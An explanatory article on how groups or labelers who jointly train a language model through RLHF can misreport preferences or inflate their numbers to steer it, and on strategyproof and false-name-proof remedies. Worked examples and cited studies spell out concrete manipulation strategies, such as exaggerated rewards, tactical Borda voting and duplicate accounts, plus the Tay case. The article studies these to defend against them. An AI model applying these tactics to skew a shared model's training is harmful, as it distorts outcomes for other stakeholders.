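# Misreporting preferences to steer a jointly trained AI model: incentives and remedies

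## How do several groups train one model, and what counts as misreporting?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use human judgments to adjust how the models respond. The judgments for any one model usually come from many people, who differ in taste, politics and what they need the model for, but who all get the same model. A person or group with a stake in the outcome may do better by exaggerating its preferences, or by overstating how many people it speaks for, than by answering honestly. Economists have long studied the same problem in voting and auctions. Most of the theory comes from social choice, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and mechanism design, the study of how to design rules that give self-interested people a reason to tell the truth.

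### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response and picks one at random according to those probabilities, which training changes. Learning to predict text from a huge body of writing makes a model fluent, but it does not make the model answer the way people want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train it to do so.

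The feedback consists of comparisons, in which a labeler (a single person who supplies feedback) reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers ask for choices instead of scores partly because two labelers may disagree about whether an answer deserves six points or eight but still agree that it is better than another.

To turn choices into numbers, developers need some assumption about how people choose. Many preference datasets, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), assume the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response x has a reward r(x), a number for how much the labeler likes it, and that the labeler picks response a over response b with probability

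P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / ( exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)) )

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. With equal rewards the labeler picks either response half the time. A gap of 1 in favour of a raises its chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Someone who slightly prefers a will still pick b fairly often, and the formula allows for that.

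The developer then fits a reward model, a function that scores each response by how much a person or group likes it. The reward model is usually a neural network, and the developer fits it by adjusting the network to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. It can then score any number of responses that no person has read.

Training against the reward model comes last. The language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the ones with high scores. Pushed too far, this goes wrong: a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what labelers judged, and among all possible responses there is bound to be some strange text with an undeserved high score. Developers guard against this with a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that keeps the new model close to the starting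 model. (The letters stand for Kullback and Leibler, who devised the measure.) Write π₀(x) for the probability that the starting model gives response x, and π(x) for the new model's probability. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the new model's responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they drift apart. Training looks for the π that maximises

(average reward under π) − λ · KL(π, π₀)

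where the number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### Several groups, one objective

Ordinary RLHF pools all labelers' choices and fits one reward model to them. An alternative keeps each group's preferences separate, where a group is a set of people with shared preferences who enter the training process as one party. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider a provider that trains one model for several such groups, which might be departments of a company or hospitals in the same city with different specialisations. These groups share core values but differ in focus, and a separate model for each would cost too much.

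Each group i reports a reward model rᵢ and a size wᵢ. The size serves as its group weight, that is, how much its preferences count. A training rule turns all the reported preferences and weights into one trained model. In the rule that Sun and colleagues study most closely, a member's gain from a model is the average reward of the model's responses, and social welfare is the sum of these gains over groups, each multiplied by the group's weight. The rule picks the model that maximises social welfare minus the penalty:

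Σᵢ wᵢ · (average of rᵢ under π) − λ · KL(π, π₀)

Other training rules exist, including ones built around fairness between groups, but weighted sums of this kind are common in practice.

The best model under this objective has a simple form, and a short argument leads to it. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another cannot raise the objective. So an extra sliver of probability must be worth the same wherever it goes, which means that for every response x

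Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(x) − λ · ( log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + 1 ) = μ

with the same number μ throughout. Solving for π(x) gives

π(x) = (1/Z) · π₀(x) · exp( Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(x) / λ )

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the trained model is proportional to the starting model times the exponential of the summed weighted rewards, divided by the penalty strength.

Suppose an emergency department with weight 3 and a pharmacy with weight 2 share a model. A question about a drug has two possible answers, one short and one detailed. The emergency department gives the short answer a reward of 1 and the detailed one 0.2. The pharmacy gives them 0.4 and 1. The weighted sums are 3.8 for the short answer and 2.6 for the detailed one. If the starting model gave each answer half the time and λ is 1, the trained model gives the short answer 77% of the time. Doubling λ to 2 lowers that to 65%. The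 compromise changes only how often the model gives each answer, and the pharmacy still gets its preferred one in about a quarter to a third of cases.

Under this formula, group i shifts the log odds between any two responses by its weight times the gap between the rewards it reports for them, divided by λ. A group can therefore gain influence by reporting a wider gap or a larger weight, and the objective includes no check that either number is true. Sun and colleagues limit the gaps by requiring rewards to be non-negative and to have either a maximum of 1 or a sum of 1, so no group can multiply all its rewards by ten. Within those limits, a group can still overstate how strongly it prefers one response to another.

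Real training only approximates this result, because the formula assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities and that the algorithm finds the true maximum. In their experiments on the small open model Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues saved computation by choosing the best model from a finite set, which they made by blending models each trained on a single reward model.

### Who supplies the feedback

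The setup in which groups hand over reward models is still mostly theoretical. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes many of the preference judgments behind existing models as the work of a very small pool of annotators, some of them inside the developer's own organisation. Developers train a reward model directly on these annotators' choices. A hired labeler probably has little stake in how the finished model behaves, and more reason to rush than to misreport strategically. Some projects have recruited more widely. PRISM, an academic dataset that began at the University of Oxford, recruited paid online workers from 33 countries, and Meta's Community Alignment dataset drew 15,000 participants from five countries through the polling firm YouGov. Other developers use a language model to make the judgments, which then depend on that model and on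 whoever writes its instructions.

Open platforms take feedback from anyone. The French government runs one, which Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe in *compar:IA*. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It gathered more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026. Visitors need no account and receive no payment, and the site doesn't record their age, profession or region, so nobody can reweight the votes to match the population. The government does not train a model on the votes itself. It publishes them, and others may train on them, although some models' licences bar training on their responses. When the team surveyed people who had requested the data, 25 replied, and eight had used it to train models.

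Collective-input exercises ask a chosen sample of the public how a model should behave. Only one of the prominent examples used the answers directly in training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes this experiment, run by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project. The two organizations recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, and told them that the result would be rules for training an AI chatbot. Participants cast 38,252 votes on short statements about how the AI should behave, and each could add their own statements after 30 votes. The team then removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant entries, leaving 275 statements.

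To choose among these, the team used software to sort the voters into two opinion groups, then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just under the effective cut-off of 0.723. Multiplying gives each group something close to a veto, because the score is zero if nobody in one group agrees. The statements that passed became a "public" constitution, and the team trained an experimental model to follow it, using a variant of RLHF in which written principles guide the training. This constitution is separate from Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company wrote for its general-access models.

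OpenAI used the public's answers less directly. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and twenty prompts, ranking four candidate responses to each and explaining their choices. Researchers compared the rankings with the Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, and found that they agreed about 80% of the time. Where they differed, the researchers drafted changes to the Spec, and an internal review adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, so the rankings could affect a model only after staff had turned them into wording and the wording had shaped the training. A participant's exaggeration would therefore have had to pass the internal review before it could affect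 a model.

The exercises of 2026 are also indirect. In September Microsoft opened a public consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft that is meant to guide model development from 2027, as Revell reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Comments can change the text before any model learns from it. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Prabhu (2026) tested AI agents that deliberated on behalf of 746 participants. The agents produced policy, and no model was trained on it. But an agent had more influence when it was instructed to be wordier or less cooperative, which a participant who cares about winning could exploit.

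### Misreports and strategyproof rules

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, first framed the problem for AI as a multi-principal assistance game, in which one machine assists several people who want different things, and any of them might gain by misrepresenting what they want. In their setting, people demonstrate a task instead of comparing responses. Both this paper and a later version with the same title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), contain an impossibility theorem and a partial way around it.

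A misreport is a false report of a group's preferences or size, made to get a better model for that group. The group's benefit from the model is measured by its true preferences. If the pharmacy in the example above claims to hate short answers when they are only its second choice, its benefit is how much it gains from the resulting model given its true, milder preferences. If the provider charges for training, a payment rule sets what each group owes based on everyone's reports, and a group's net gain is its benefit minus that charge.

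A rule is strategyproof, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible, if no party can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Sun and colleagues require that honesty leave a group at least as well off as any false report, for every possible true reward model and true size and every combination of reports from the other groups. A weaker standard would require this only when all the other groups are honest, but each group would then have to guess how the others behave. Under a strategyproof rule, a group needs no information about the others to decide what to report.

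Since exact guarantees are hard to get, researchers also study approximately strategyproof rules, which limit what a party can gain by misreporting to a stated small amount. Sun and colleagues prove such a bound for a rule with payments when the reward models contain errors. If no reward is off by more than ε, a group of size wᵢ can gain at most 2wᵢε by misreporting. For a group of five and a maximum error of 0.01, the limit is 0.1, out of a total benefit that could be as high as 5. A group has no reason to misreport if working out a profitable lie would take more effort than that gain is worth.

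A lot of bad feedback is not strategic. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues modelled people who choose each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward, so they usually pick what they like best but sometimes slip. With two options, this has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, so RLHF already accounts for ordinary noise, and more comparisons reduce its effect. Carelessness is harder to average out. Termignon and colleagues suspect that some compar:IA visitors vote without reading both responses, or go by length and tone. If many visitors favour long answers for that reason, their errors all point the same way. These voters are not trying to get anything from the model, so a better incentive to be truthful would not fix the problem, but getting them to read both responses might.

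Sabotage is different again, because a saboteur wants to make the model bad or embarrass its developer, and has no interest in using the result. Strategyproofness offers little protection against this, since it only ensures that people have no reason to hide what they want. If a saboteur honestly reported a preference for harmful responses, a strategyproof rule would still count that preference. Keeping saboteurs out, or discarding what they send, is a separate task from giving people a reason to be honest.

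Strategy and sabotage can be hard to tell apart in practice. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the tweets people sent it, and in less than 24 hours a group of pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues point out that these users wanted offensive entertainment, and compare their extreme tweets to the exaggerations of someone trying to pull a compromise towards their own side. On that reading, a prankster was misreporting if he sent worse tweets than he enjoyed in order to get a bot he would enjoy, but the same tweets would have been sabotage if he only wanted to humiliate Microsoft.

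An extreme report can be honest. Some people loathe a certain kind of response, and a score of zero from them is accurate. The same score from someone who only mildly dislikes the response is a misreport, and a developer who sees only the score cannot tell the two apart.

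## How does an exaggerated preference move the trained model?

When a prompt has only two possible answers, a group can exaggerate only by overstating how much it prefers one to the other. With three or more, it also has to decide what to report about compromise answers, which nobody loves but most people can accept. A small example shows how much this decision matters.

### Three responses and two groups

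Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the starting model gives each of them a third of the time. Two groups, each with three people, share the model, and the penalty strength λ is 1. Members of group 1 truly value the responses at 1, 0.7 and 0.2. Members of group 2 value them the other way round, at 0.2, 0.7 and 1, so both groups find B decent.

If both groups are honest, the weighted sums are 3 × (1 + 0.2) = 3.6 for A, 3 × (0.7 + 0.7) = 4.2 for B and 3.6 for C. Taking exponentials and dividing by their total gives probabilities of 0.262, 0.477 and 0.262. A member of group 1 gets 0.262 × 1 + 0.477 × 0.7 + 0.262 × 0.2 = 0.648, and a member of group 2 gets the same.

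If group 1 instead reports (1, 0, 0), as if it valued only A, the sums become 3.6, 2.1 and 3.0, and the probabilities become 0.564, 0.126 and 0.310. B's probability drops sharply because only group 2 still supports it. By their true values, group 1's members now get 0.714 each and group 2's get 0.511.

Most of group 1's gain comes from understating the value of C. If it had lowered only C and told the truth about A and B, reporting (1, 0.7, 0), its members would have got 0.708. Also reporting 0 for B adds less than 0.007 to that, but it lowers what group 2 gets from 0.601 to 0.511.

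Group 2 can do the same in reverse. The table gives the gain per member for honesty and for two kinds of lie, with group 1's gain listed first. A group that "backs only its favourite" reports 1 for that response and 0 for the others. A group that "backs its favourite and B" reports 1 for both and 0 for the response it likes least.

| | Group 2 is honest | Group 2 backs only C | Group 2 backs C and B |
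|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1 is honest** | 0.648, 0.648 | 0.511, 0.714 | 0.644, 0.704 |
| **Group 1 backs only A** | 0.714, 0.511 | 0.602, 0.602 | 0.633, 0.633 |
| **Group 1 backs A and B** | 0.704, 0.644 | 0.633, 0.633 | 0.691, 0.691 |

If the groups could only report honestly or back a single favourite, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would do better by lying whatever the other did, so both would lie and get 0.602 each, instead of the 0.648 each would get if both were honest.

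But if the other group backs only C, group 1 does better by promoting B than by burying it, because B is now its best way to keep the model from giving C. When both groups reason this way, they end up in the bottom right corner of the table. If the groups cannot lie about their sizes, this is the only pair of reports where neither group can gain by changing its own report. The model then gives B 91% of the time, and every member gets 0.691, more than if both groups had reported honestly.

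So two parties can both gain by exaggerating, but the trained model moves further from the starting model. Together, their reports make the case for B look five times as strong as it is, which outweighs the KL penalty. The KL divergence rises from 0.04 to 0.73, and the provider's objective, total true gain minus the penalty, falls from 3.84 to 3.41. This drift does no harm in a toy example with three sensible responses, but in real training it would weaken the penalty's protection against strange, overrated text.

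### When a profitable lie exists

Sun and colleagues prove that the example is typical. Their results cover any training rule that maximises social welfare minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, provided that the trained model gives every response some probability and nobody pays for influence. They leave out the simplest lie, which is overstating a group's size.

Their first theorem covers a group that gives every response a reward above zero. If the group likes some responses better than others, it has a lie that leaves it better off than reporting honestly, whatever the other groups report. When the provider requires each group's highest reward to be 1, the group lowers the score of the response it likes least. Training then moves probability from that response to the rest, all of which the group likes at least as much and some of which it likes more. If the provider instead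 requires the rewards to sum to 1, the group moves a little of its score from its worst response to its best, and a similar argument works.

The theorem has one exception, a group that values all responses equally. Such a group gets the same benefit from every possible model, so it gains nothing by misreporting its preferences.

That leaves groups whose least-liked response already has a reward of zero, which they cannot lower any further. For these Sun and colleagues work out how a small change in one reported reward affects the group's benefit. With a KL penalty their test takes a simple form. Write V for the average reward that a member currently gets from the model. If the group slightly raises its reported reward for response x, each member's benefit changes at the rate

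(wᵢ/λ) · π(x) · ( rᵢ(x) − V )

The group gains by overstating every response that is better than its average reward, V, and understating every response that is worse. When the highest reward has to be 1, the group can gain by lying whenever some response has a true reward strictly between 0 and 1 that differs from V. All the in-between rewards would equal V only by coincidence. The conditions are more complicated when rewards must sum to 1, but Sun and colleagues argue that the group can very likely gain by lying in that case too.

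The formula also explains why group 1's treatment of B changes in the example. Under honest reports V is 0.648, so B, at 0.7, is slightly better than average and group 1 would gain from giving it a small boost. Once group 1 has lowered C to zero, V rises to 0.708. B is now below average, so group 1 does better by pushing it down. If group 2 then retaliates by backing only C, V drops well below 0.7 and group 1 gains from boosting B again.

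Some groups therefore have nothing to exaggerate. A group may care only whether a response is acceptable, so that its true reward is 1 for every acceptable response and 0 for every other. If the provider requires the highest reward to be 1, this group's honest report is already as extreme as the provider allows. Groups are tempted to lie when they have mild preferences, which an honest report would show as mild.

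Sun and colleagues tested whether such lies benefit the liar outside the formula by running the two-group game with Llama 2 7B. In one version, the first group wanted harmless answers and the second wanted funny ones. In another, the groups cared about the quality of summaries and their faithfulness to the original text. A lying group reported its own reward model minus a fraction of the other group's, so it appeared to dislike what the other group liked. When the lying group paid nothing, it gained more as the fraction grew. Existing reward models stood in for the groups, so the experiment shows that the lie shifts a real language model's behavior, but not that real groups would lie this way.

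### Lying through comparisons

A group that submits a reward model can lie by writing down false numbers, whereas a labeler has to lie by choosing a response they don't prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models such a labeler as someone who adopts a false set of preferences and answers every comparison as a person with those preferences would, including that person's occasional mistakes.

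A response's features are its measurable properties, such as length or formality. A labeler's reward for a response is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the labeler cares about it. The first example has two labelers and two features. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and labeler 2 only about the second, so their true parameters are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0).

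Response a is worth 1/2 to each labeler, for a total of 1. Response b is worth 3/4 to labeler 1 and nothing to labeler 2, for a total of 3/4. A training rule that picks the response with the highest total therefore picks a. Suppose labeler 1 misreports her parameters as (1, −1), as if she disliked the second feature as much as she likes the first. Her reported reward for a drops to 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, while her reported reward for b stays at 3/4. The reported totals become 1/2 for a and 3/4 for b, so the rule picks b, and labeler 1 gets 3/4 instead of 1/2.

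The lie would be hard to detect from a few dozen of labeler 1's comparisons between a and b. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, she picks b 56% of the time if she is honest, because the true gap is only 1/4, and 68% of the time if she lies.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use this example against Pessimistic Social Welfare, a published training method that maximises the labelers' total reward and estimates cautiously where data are scarce. They assume unlimited data, so this caution has no effect. Almost the same example defeats MaxMin-RLHF, which aims for fairness by picking the response that is best for the worst-off labeler. In this version, labeler 2 cares equally about both features, with parameters (1/2, 1/2). If both labelers report honestly, the method picks a, which gives each of them 1/2, whereas b would give labeler 2 only 3/8. When labeler 1 tells the same lie, she appears to get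 nothing from a, so the method switches to b and rewards her for seeming worse off than she is.

Labeler 1's lie reduces the pair's total benefit by a quarter. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single liar can eliminate almost all of the total benefit. Their construction works with any number of labelers. Suppose there are eleven, and the strongest preference the method accepts is 10. Ten of the labelers care about accuracy with strength 1 each. Response a scores just under 1 on accuracy, so it is worth almost 10 in total. The eleventh labeler gets nothing from a and 0.01 from response b, which has a trace of something he likes. The others get nothing from b.

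Response b also scores almost 1 on a third feature that nobody cares about, say old-fashioned spelling. The eleventh labeler claims to care only about old-fashioned spelling, with strength 10. His claim makes b look worth slightly more than a, so the rule picks b. He gains 0.01, while the true total falls from almost 10 to 0.01.

He needs the irrelevant feature because the one he really likes is barely present in b. Claiming to love that one with strength 10 would add only 0.1 to b's total. Old-fashioned spelling is plentiful in b and missing from a, so claiming to love it favors b much more. The other ten are indifferent to spelling, so their honest answers don't offset his claim.

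This worst case depends on two assumptions. The first is that the others' preferences are mild compared with the strongest that the method accepts, so that one exaggerated report can count as much as ten honest ones. The second is that the trained model always gives whichever answer has the higher total. With a KL penalty of strength 1 and a starting model that gives a and b equally often, two nearly equal totals would produce a model that gives each about half the time, and the lie would destroy half the benefit instead of nearly all of it. But the penalty is a weak defence, because if the other ten cared half as much, the same lie would take the model from giving a 99% of the time to giving b 99% of the time.

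### Pooled answers and the Borda count

The methods above estimate each labeler's preferences separately, whereas ordinary RLHF fits a single reward model to everyone's pooled answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what that model represents when labelers disagree. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeler's choice but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity.

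They prove that the fitted model ranks responses by their Borda count. In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival that a voter places below it. For pooled comparisons, the equivalent is a response's average win rate against each of the others. At the best fit, the predicted number of wins for each response has to match its actual number, since otherwise raising or lowering its reward would improve the fit. A response with a higher reward has more predicted wins against the same field, so ranking responses by reward also ranks them by win rate.

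The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score, and pairs drawn evenly from all possible pairs. The last assumption matters in practice. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example where the combined preferences of three types of annotator form a cycle, and the fitted rewards depend on which comparisons the dataset contains. Siththaranjan and colleagues checked their result in a small simulation where some options were worth a lot to half the people and nothing to the rest. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average of people's true values.

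A Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. For a minority, being able to afford college depends on that information. Pooled training counts each person's preference equally, however strong it is, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

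A labeler who always picks the response she prefers cannot exaggerate by picking it any harder, but the Borda count invites a different lie, which voting theorists have long known about. A voter can rank a strong rival below options she likes even less. Suppose three labelers prefer A to B to C, and two prefer B to A to C. Honest answers give A 8 points, B 7 and C none. If the two who favor B pretend to prefer C to A, by picking C whenever the two are compared, A drops to 6 points while B keeps its 7 and gets the highest reward. The other three can respond by pretending to prefer C to B, which gives A the highest score again, with 6 points. C, which all five like least, now has 5 points and B has 4, so a model that still gives every response some probability will produce C more often than B.

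An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training on preferences can amount to a Borda count even when developers intend to stay neutral about how to combine people's views. Developers who don't realize that their training method works as a voting rule are unlikely to look for tactical voting.

A block of labelers can shift a pooled reward model even without lying. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was more harmless. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model fitted only to the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time. A model fitted to both sets of judgments did so 25% of the time. These raters were all following their instructions, so a faction that chose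 its answers to cause such a shift would presumably cause one at least as large.

By contrast, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that pooled RLHF is strategyproof if rewards are linear in known features, labelers always pick the response they prefer, and the trained model faces the same mix of pairwise choices that the labelers did. Under these conditions, the model has the same effect on everyone's welfare as a procedure that answers each question by picking a labeler at random and copying that person's choice. A false answer can then only push the model away from the response the labeler prefers on that question.

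The two results are consistent because they assume the trained model does different things. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two options at a time. In the example with five labelers, this model would choose between A and C separately, so the two who favour B would gain nothing by misreporting which of those they prefer. Ranking A below C helps them only because training then favours whichever response scores best overall, as it normally does for a chatbot that can give any response. The guarantee also weakens when labelers' choices are noisy. Someone with a slight preference for b might honestly pick it 56% of the time, and picking it every time gives her more influence than her preference warrants.

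### When everyone exaggerates

If one party can gain by exaggerating, the others have the same reason to do it. *The Battling Influencers Game* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) models what happens when every party can exaggerate. Each party has a target and wants the model to end up as close to it as possible. Each submits a report from a limited range, and the model ends up at a weighted sum of the reports. A Nash equilibrium is a set of reports from which no party can gain by changing its own report alone.

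In a simple example, two parties with equal weight each report a preferred position between 0 and 6, and training puts the model at the average. If one party wants the model at 2 and the other wants it at 5, honest reports put it at 3.5. The first party then lowers its report to pull the model towards 2, the second raises its own in response, and they continue until their reports reach 0 and 6, which puts the model at 3. Any other pair of targets on opposite sides of 3, such as 1 and 4, would give the same result. Once both parties are at their limits, the outcome depends on the range the developer chose, not on how far each party wanted to move the model.

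If both targets lie on the same side of the scale's midpoint, one party gets exactly the result it wants. Suppose the targets are 1 and 2. The first party reports 0, the lowest value allowed, and the second reports 4, so the average is 2. The second party gets its target by claiming to lean towards the high end of the scale, although its real target is near the low end.

Wu and colleagues prove that in equilibrium, every party except at most one exaggerates as much as it can. A party whose report is inside the allowed range can still move that report in any direction, and will do so unless the model already matches its target exactly. The model cannot exactly match two different targets, so at most one party's report can be inside the range, and all the others are at the edge.

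The result requires all the targets to be different. If two parties want the same thing, both can stay inside the range. When reports cover several issues, a report at the edge of the range need not be extreme on every issue. In one of the paper's examples, two parties disagree about one issue and agree about another. Both go to the limit on the first issue, but on the second they can report anything, including moderate positions, as long as the two reports cancel out.

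The weighted sum is also a simplification, since RLHF fits a reward model to comparisons. Wu and colleagues tested this case in a simulation where responses were numbers between −10 and 10 and each party labeled 10,000 pairs of them using the Bradley–Terry formula. The parties' true targets were −0.1 and 0.3, but they could claim any target from −1 to 1. With honest labels, the fitted model's target was 0.103, close to the average of the true targets. The first party then relabeled its pairs as if its target were −0.536, which moved the model to −0.101. The second party responded by claiming a target of 1, which moved the model to 0.209. The first then claimed −1, which moved the model to 0.024, and neither party could improve its result by changing its claim again. Compared with honest labeling, the model ended closer to the first party's target and further from the second's, because the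 first party's target was nearer to the middle of the allowed range.

Nobody has shown that people would play the game this way, and the simulation involved no people and no language model. It does show that fitting one model to pooled comparisons can behave much like taking an average, at least when only one issue is at stake, and averaging gives people a reason to escalate like this. In the three-response example, both groups also escalate until they reach the limits of what they can report. But there they can both promote a compromise, and each group ends up better off than if both had reported honestly.

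### How much a manipulator must know

A group can benefit from some lies without knowing anything about the other groups. For example, lowering the score of its least-liked response helps it whatever the others report. Wu and colleagues find something similar for a party that has no particular target and wants to move the model as far as possible in its own direction. Its best report is the most extreme one the rules allow, and it can work this out without knowing the other parties' aims, reports or weights.

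To get the most out of lying, a party usually has to know something about the other side's preferences or what it will report. In the three-response example, group 1 should understate its preference for B if group 2 is honest and overstate it if group 2 backs only C. Subtracting the other side's reward model, as in the Llama 2 experiment, also requires some idea of what the other side wants.

Fickinger and colleagues show how a well-informed manipulator could calculate the best lie. The machine in their setting imitates several people by matching the average of their demonstrations on a list of features, such as how often a path crosses a certain kind of ground. A person who knows this can work backwards. With N people, the ideal demonstration has features equal to

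N × (the features she wants the machine to have) − (the sum of everyone else's features)

If one of two participants wants the machine to cross grass four times and the other demonstrates one crossing, the first should demonstrate seven. The ideal demonstration may be physically impossible, so the algorithm looks for the closest feasible one. It runs in polynomial time, meaning its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. That matters because voting theorists had hoped that some systems would be safe in practice if the best lie were too hard to compute. When Fickinger and colleagues tried the algorithm on a small grid of squares, it found the best lie very quickly.

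The second half of the formula depends on what everyone else demonstrated, so the manipulator needs to know their demonstrations to work out her best lie. She also needs to know the features and the learning method. The first party in Wu and colleagues' simulation had similar advantages. It saw all the training data, could rerun the fitting, and found its false target after six rounds of trial and error. A labeler working for an AI company would normally have none of these advantages. She sees only the pairs she labels, and the reward model is a neural network, for which no comparable shortcut is known.

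How much a party loses by guessing its opponent's report wrong depends on its preferences. In the three-response example, the loss is small. If group 1 backs only A when it should have promoted B as well, it gets 0.602 instead of 0.633. If it promotes both when it should have backed only A, it gets 0.704 instead of 0.714. Both misreports still do better than an honest report against either opponent. A party with a specific target runs a greater risk because it can overshoot. Suppose the party in the simulation with a target of −0.1 reports −0.5 to offset an opponent it expects to report 0.3, but the opponent reports −0.1. The average is then −0.3, whereas an honest report would have put the model at −0.1, matching both the party's target and the opponent's report.

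## What can a group gain by overstating its size or multiplying its voices?

A group's weight multiplies every reward it reports, so a group can gain influence by overstating its size even if it tells the truth about its preferences. In the three-response example, each group has three members. Suppose group 1 reports its true rewards but claims to have six members. The weighted sums become 6.6 for A, 6.3 for B and 4.2 for C, and the model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.546, 0.404 and 0.050. The expected reward for each member of group 1 rises from 0.648 to 0.839, while that for each member of group 2 falls from 0.648 to 0.442.

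This lie gains group 1 much more than backing only A with an honest headcount, which gave its members 0.714. The provider keeps rewards between 0 and 1, which limits how far a group can exaggerate its preferences, but a headcount has no built-in upper limit. If group 1 claimed thirty members, the model would give A 99.9% of the time. Group 1 can also combine the two lies by claiming six members and backing only A, which gets it 0.976 per member and leaves group 2 with 0.226.

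A group needs to know nothing about the others to tell this lie. With a KL penalty, as group i raises its claimed size, each member's benefit changes at the rate

(1/λ) · (variance of rᵢ under π)

The variance measures how much the reward differs across the model's responses. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the group values all the responses equally. So a group that reports its true rewards benefits from claiming to be larger, whatever anyone else reports. By contrast, whether group 1 should overstate or understate its liking for B depended on what group 2 was doing.

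Sun and colleagues tested what a group gains by overstating its size in experiments with Llama 2 7B, using pairs of groups with three and seven members, five and five, and seven and three. When groups paid nothing, the lying group's benefit rose with the size it claimed. The right charges can deter this lie as well as lies about preferences.

If both groups in the example claim six members, neither gets the model to favor its preferred option between A and C, though the model gives B 62% of the time instead of 48%, and every member gets 0.662. Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving λ, so the two lies together weaken the KL penalty. Sun and colleagues assume a publicly known maximum size. Since a larger claim always helps, every group that reports its preferences honestly would claim that maximum, and the training rule would then give a group of three the same weight as a group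 of six.

### Extra accounts and extra labels

A company that trains one model for several departments can check their headcounts against its payroll, but an open platform has no similar record. Visitors to compar:IA, for example, vote without an account, so the site has no list of voters to show whether two votes came from the same person.

Someone with a single account can also gain influence by answering more often, because ordinary RLHF pools all comparisons and counts each one equally. Suppose nine people each compare responses a and b ten times and always pick a, while a tenth person compares them 100 times and always picks b. Response b wins 100 of the 190 comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher, although nine of the ten people prefer a. A training rule can prevent this by estimating each labeler's preferences separately and then adding up the estimates. Extra answers then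 only make the estimate for that labeler more accurate, though a labeler can still gain influence by opening more accounts.

A rule is false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by taking part under more than one name. Makoto Yokoo and co-authors first studied this property in auctions, where a rule can be strategyproof without being false-name-proof. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives an example with two items for sale, in which each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. One bidder offers $100 for the pair. A second bidder values the pair at $80, so an honest bid loses. But if she enters under two names and bids $80 for one item under each, her bids total $160 and she wins both items. Given the other name's $80 bid, each name could have won with $20, so she pays $40 for the pair.

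The payment rule that Sun and colleagues propose belongs to the same family and has the same weakness. In the three-response example, group 1's net gain under that rule is 1.54 if it is honest and 1.28 if it claims six members, so it loses by inflating its size. But its net gain rises to 2.01 if it registers as two separate groups of three.

### What a rule can do when accounts are free

When there are two options and each person has one vote, majority rule is strategyproof but not false-name-proof, because a voter who is outnumbered two to one can use extra accounts to cast three votes and win. Random dictatorship, which picks one participant by lottery and follows that person's preferences, is not false-name-proof either, because each extra account raises a participant's chance of being picked. Wojtowicz and colleagues' guarantee for pooled RLHF depends on the model having the same effect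 as copying a randomly chosen labeler, so it doesn't protect against duplicate accounts.

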